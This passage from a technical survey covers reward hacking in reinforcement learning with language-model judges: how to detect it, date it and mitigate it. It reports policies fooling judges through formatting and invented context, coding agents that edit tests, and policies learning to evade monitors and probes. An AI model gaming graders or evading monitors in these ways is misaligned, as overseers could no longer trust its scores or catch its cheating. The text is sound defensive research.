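Mahmoud and colleagues devised a more specific measure for judges that use rubrics. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions, and compared the probabilities the policy assigned to these answers with and without the rubric. If the two probabilities are close, the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in its prompt. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the score from their panel of three frontier models, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. The measure needs no outside judge, but four runs are weak evidence for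 relying on it alone.

### A second judge of a different kind

When a task has no gold labels, a stronger judge's grades can be used instead. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to a separate medical benchmark. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, too much to grade every answer in training. The policy's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. By step 600, the policy was worse than at step 240.

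Yang and colleagues look only at whether two judges' scores diverge, and ignore the size of the gap between them. One judge may be stricter than the other, which lowers its whole curve by a constant but can't make one curve fall while the other rises. This reasoning fails if the second judge's own errors change as the policy changes, for instance because the policy has learned to fool both judges.

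In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained policies while Qwen3 235B monitored them for cheating, and the monitor's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges that were not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. The refusal exploit described earlier also worked on two judges that the policy had never trained against. A second language model is therefore only a partial safeguard. A simple program that searches the text for the reference answer is less accurate, but headings and flattery don't affect it.

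### Reading accepted answers

None of these checks identifies the exploit, so someone has to read answers that the judge accepted, ideally next to answers to the same questions from the start of training. Reading fifty answers will reveal any common pattern, but if only 2% of answers contain the exploit, there is a 36% chance that none of the fifty does. Readers also miss plausible mistakes unless they check each answer against the truth.

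Once a suspicious habit turns up, a simple program can often measure how common it is at a few widely spaced checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), and then at closer ones around the point where it began to rise. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints is not enough to date the exploit. In one test, a language model that compared only those two recognised the exploit correctly but dated its start to step 631, although it had begun around step 116.

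### Tracing a false score on SimpleQA

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that Su and colleagues found by accident while comparing 16 training runs, one for each combination of four models and four task mixtures. For factual questions, GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer, using the long grading prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from another dataset, HotpotQA. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o accepted about 5% of the model's answers to SimpleQA questions, which were not part of the training. The acceptance rate then rose to about 95% within a few hundred steps. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar jump.

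Su first checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference, down from 8.0% before training. Of the 47 accepted answers, 40 did not contain the reference. Su's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, but the detailed results show it is a share of all answers. Su does not explain why acceptance was so much lower on this sample than on the training curve.

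GPT-4o graded the same answers five more times and accepted between 32% and 34% of them each time, so the error was systematic rather than due to chance.

Su then read the answers and counted their features. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The answers were also longer and full of bullet points and bold text.

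To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to several models' answers without changing their content, then judged the answers again. Acceptance of the untrained model's SimpleQA answers rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when a different model did the reformatting. The hacking model's acceptance rate on SimpleQA rose 10 points with GPT-4o's reformatting and fell about 1 point with the other model's. On HotpotQA, it fell 4 to 5 points with both.

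Formatting therefore influences GPT-4o, but it reproduced only about half of the increase from 5.3% to 31.3%. The invented context may explain some of the rest. The test also isn't conclusive, because a model that rewrites an answer may correct it by accident, and Su doesn't report a count of reference answers after the reformatting.

Su replaced the grading prompt with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. No hacking appeared in the many runs that followed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since 15 of the 16 original runs showed none with the old prompt either. The new judge also grades both training and evaluation, so an exploit that worked on it would raise both scores.

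A policy with 4 billion parameters learned to exploit the judge in this case, even though the judge was not small and had access to the reference answer. A simple text search revealed the exploit.

### Experiments with planted biases

Detectors are hard to test on real training runs because nobody knows exactly when hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by planting a known bias. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, and the reward was a rubric score from Qwen3.5-27B plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. They could therefore track the rubric score and the bonus separately. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had become a substantial part of the reward and the feature was common in top-scoring answers.

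The experiments covered four features on two tasks, medical questions and instruction following. Six of the eight runs led to hacking. The table compares when hacking actually began with the estimates of two detectors.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Hacking began (step) | Search agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | polite closing phrases | 68 | 75 | missed |
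| Medical | particular words | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Instructions | particular words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions | a three-part format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Medical | self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |
| Instructions | self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

Hacking tended to begin earlier when the feature was already correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps. Ordinary learning then made the feature more common before the bonus had much effect. In the two runs without hacking, the feature was rare for that kind of task.

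Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In every run except the one with the three-part format, use of the feature grew by at least 40% within 100 steps. On medical questions, the share of top-scoring answers that contained the particular words rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. A check every 20 steps could have missed the entire rise. The three-part format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, probably because it was hard for the small policy to write. Even when asked for this format directly, the policy succeeded only 66% of the time.

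The search agent was a language model with tools for reading the training log. It saw the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean score. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the policy was exploiting, and narrowed down when the exploitation began. The fixed monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed half the cases, and seeing the scores didn't help. A gradual change of style is hard to notice without something to compare it with. The agent cost about 5 cents per run and the monitor less than a cent.

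The agent's results probably overstate how well it detects hacking. It read complete logs after training had finished, when the exploit was most obvious. All six logs contained hacking, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. The planted features were also surface features, which are easier to spot than a wrong step in a proof.

### How well strong models recognise cheating

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested how well language models detect cheating by coding agents. The agents worked on 154 difficult programming problems in a folder that also held the test cases, so they could cheat by copying the expected outputs or editing the tests. The detectors received each problem and the final program.

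On the problems with a clear specification, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known mistakes, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program. Hidden tests added little. Some programs passed them with shortcuts that would fail on other inputs, and some honest programs failed a hidden test. The 308 programs used to compare the detectors contained only 12 confirmed hacks, most of them on the nine problems with faulty or ambiguous tests. People reviewed the flagged programs but only spot-checked the others, so the figures may omit hacks that escaped every check.

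Across all problems, GPT-5 missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest programs. Gabor and colleagues note that the research group METR found the same miss rate on more complex tasks, and a false alarm rate of 4.6%.

Detectors did much worse on a harder test. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) used 517 long transcripts of coding work, about half of which contained one of 54 kinds of hack. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it saw one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. F1 penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. A developer who uses a strong model as a detector should therefore show it a group of answers together. None of the coding agents in either study had trained against the detector, so the results don't show how long its accuracy would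 last if they did.

### Stopping and rolling back

When several checks indicate exploitation, the first step is to stop the run and keep the checkpoint with the best gold score. In Yang and colleagues' science run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5%, then averaged 50.4% over steps 400 to 600. Their remedy, described below, raised that average to 57.4%. Stopping at the peak would have kept a score about 10 points higher than the remedy's, although the highest point of a noisy curve slightly overstates the checkpoint's quality.

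None of these studies directly tested rolling back, which means resuming training from an earlier checkpoint. Restarting with the same judge will probably lead to the same exploit, so the judge or another part of the training setup has to change too. Blocking one pattern may not be enough, since it delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps in Lyu and colleagues' runs. Resuming from the last checkpoint before the alarm is also risky, because a policy that rarely hacks may be about to do so far more often. A checkpoint from before the exploit began to spread is safer.

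### Changing the judge or the rubric

Replacing the judge helps if the new one is harder to fool during training, but this can't be determined from its accuracy on fixed answers. Wong and colleagues compared four large models as monitors on a programming task. All four had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less of it during training. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Turning on reasoning made Qwen3 235B a better monitor but GLM 5.1 a worse one.

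A rubric also lets developers keep the same judge and vary what it rewards. Yang and colleagues' rubric dropout ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. The method needs no extra judge calls. For policies from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at least one of the two dropout rates gave better scores late in training than the full rubric on both medical and science questions. Scores still declined, but more slowly. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most left the policy slightly worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

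### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

A developer can also build the detector into training, so that an answer flagged as a hack loses reward. Wong and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on the programming task, where the policy could cheat by replacing the function that runs the tests. They ran each experiment ten times, and with Qwen3 235B as the detector and a simple penalty, most runs still ended in hacking.

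Some arithmetic explains why the detector's accuracy has to hold up. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, and passing the tests earns another 3. Suppose the penalty is also 3 points, honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, and the detector is right 90% of the time about both hacks and honest attempts:

- Hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.90 × 3 = 0.8
- Honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.10 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty earns the policy more reward than hacking only if the detector catches more than 75% of hacks. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy and random errors suppressed hacking, but the real detector made errors that the policy could learn. During training with the real detector, the share of hacks followed by an explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both additions made the judge more likely to miss the hack.

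Small or rare penalties did not stop the hacking. Larger penalties and a more sensitive detector suppressed it better, but they also strengthened the policy's incentive to evade the detector. When the penalty was proportional to the detector's score and counted twice as much as correctness, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers.

Discarding flagged answers gives the policy less information about the detector than penalising them does. This worked when the detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity instead of its text. Penalising flagged answers taught the policy to change that activity so that the probe no longer detected its hacks. Discarding them did not, though the policy could still use hacks that the probe had missed from the start. When the detector was a language model, discarding had no advantage over penalising.

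Training on easier questions reduced hacking with or without a detector. Without one, all runs on hard questions ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on easy questions, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. This fits the earlier finding that exploits get larger advantages on hard questions.

On two other tasks, Wong and colleagues then combined a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier questions. In medical chat, where the policy could raise its score by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, hacking fell by 23 percentage points to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. In biography writing, where invented facts raised the score, hacking fell by 86 points, compared with only 9 points for a probe with similar improvements.

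In the programming and medical tasks, the detector added a penalty to a reward that came from elsewhere. When a small judge supplies the whole reward, a detector has more to correct, so these results may overstate how well a penalty would work there. Once a detector affects the reward, the policy trains against it, so it is no longer an independent check. The gold sample should therefore stay out of the reward, even after a penalty seems to have solved the problem.
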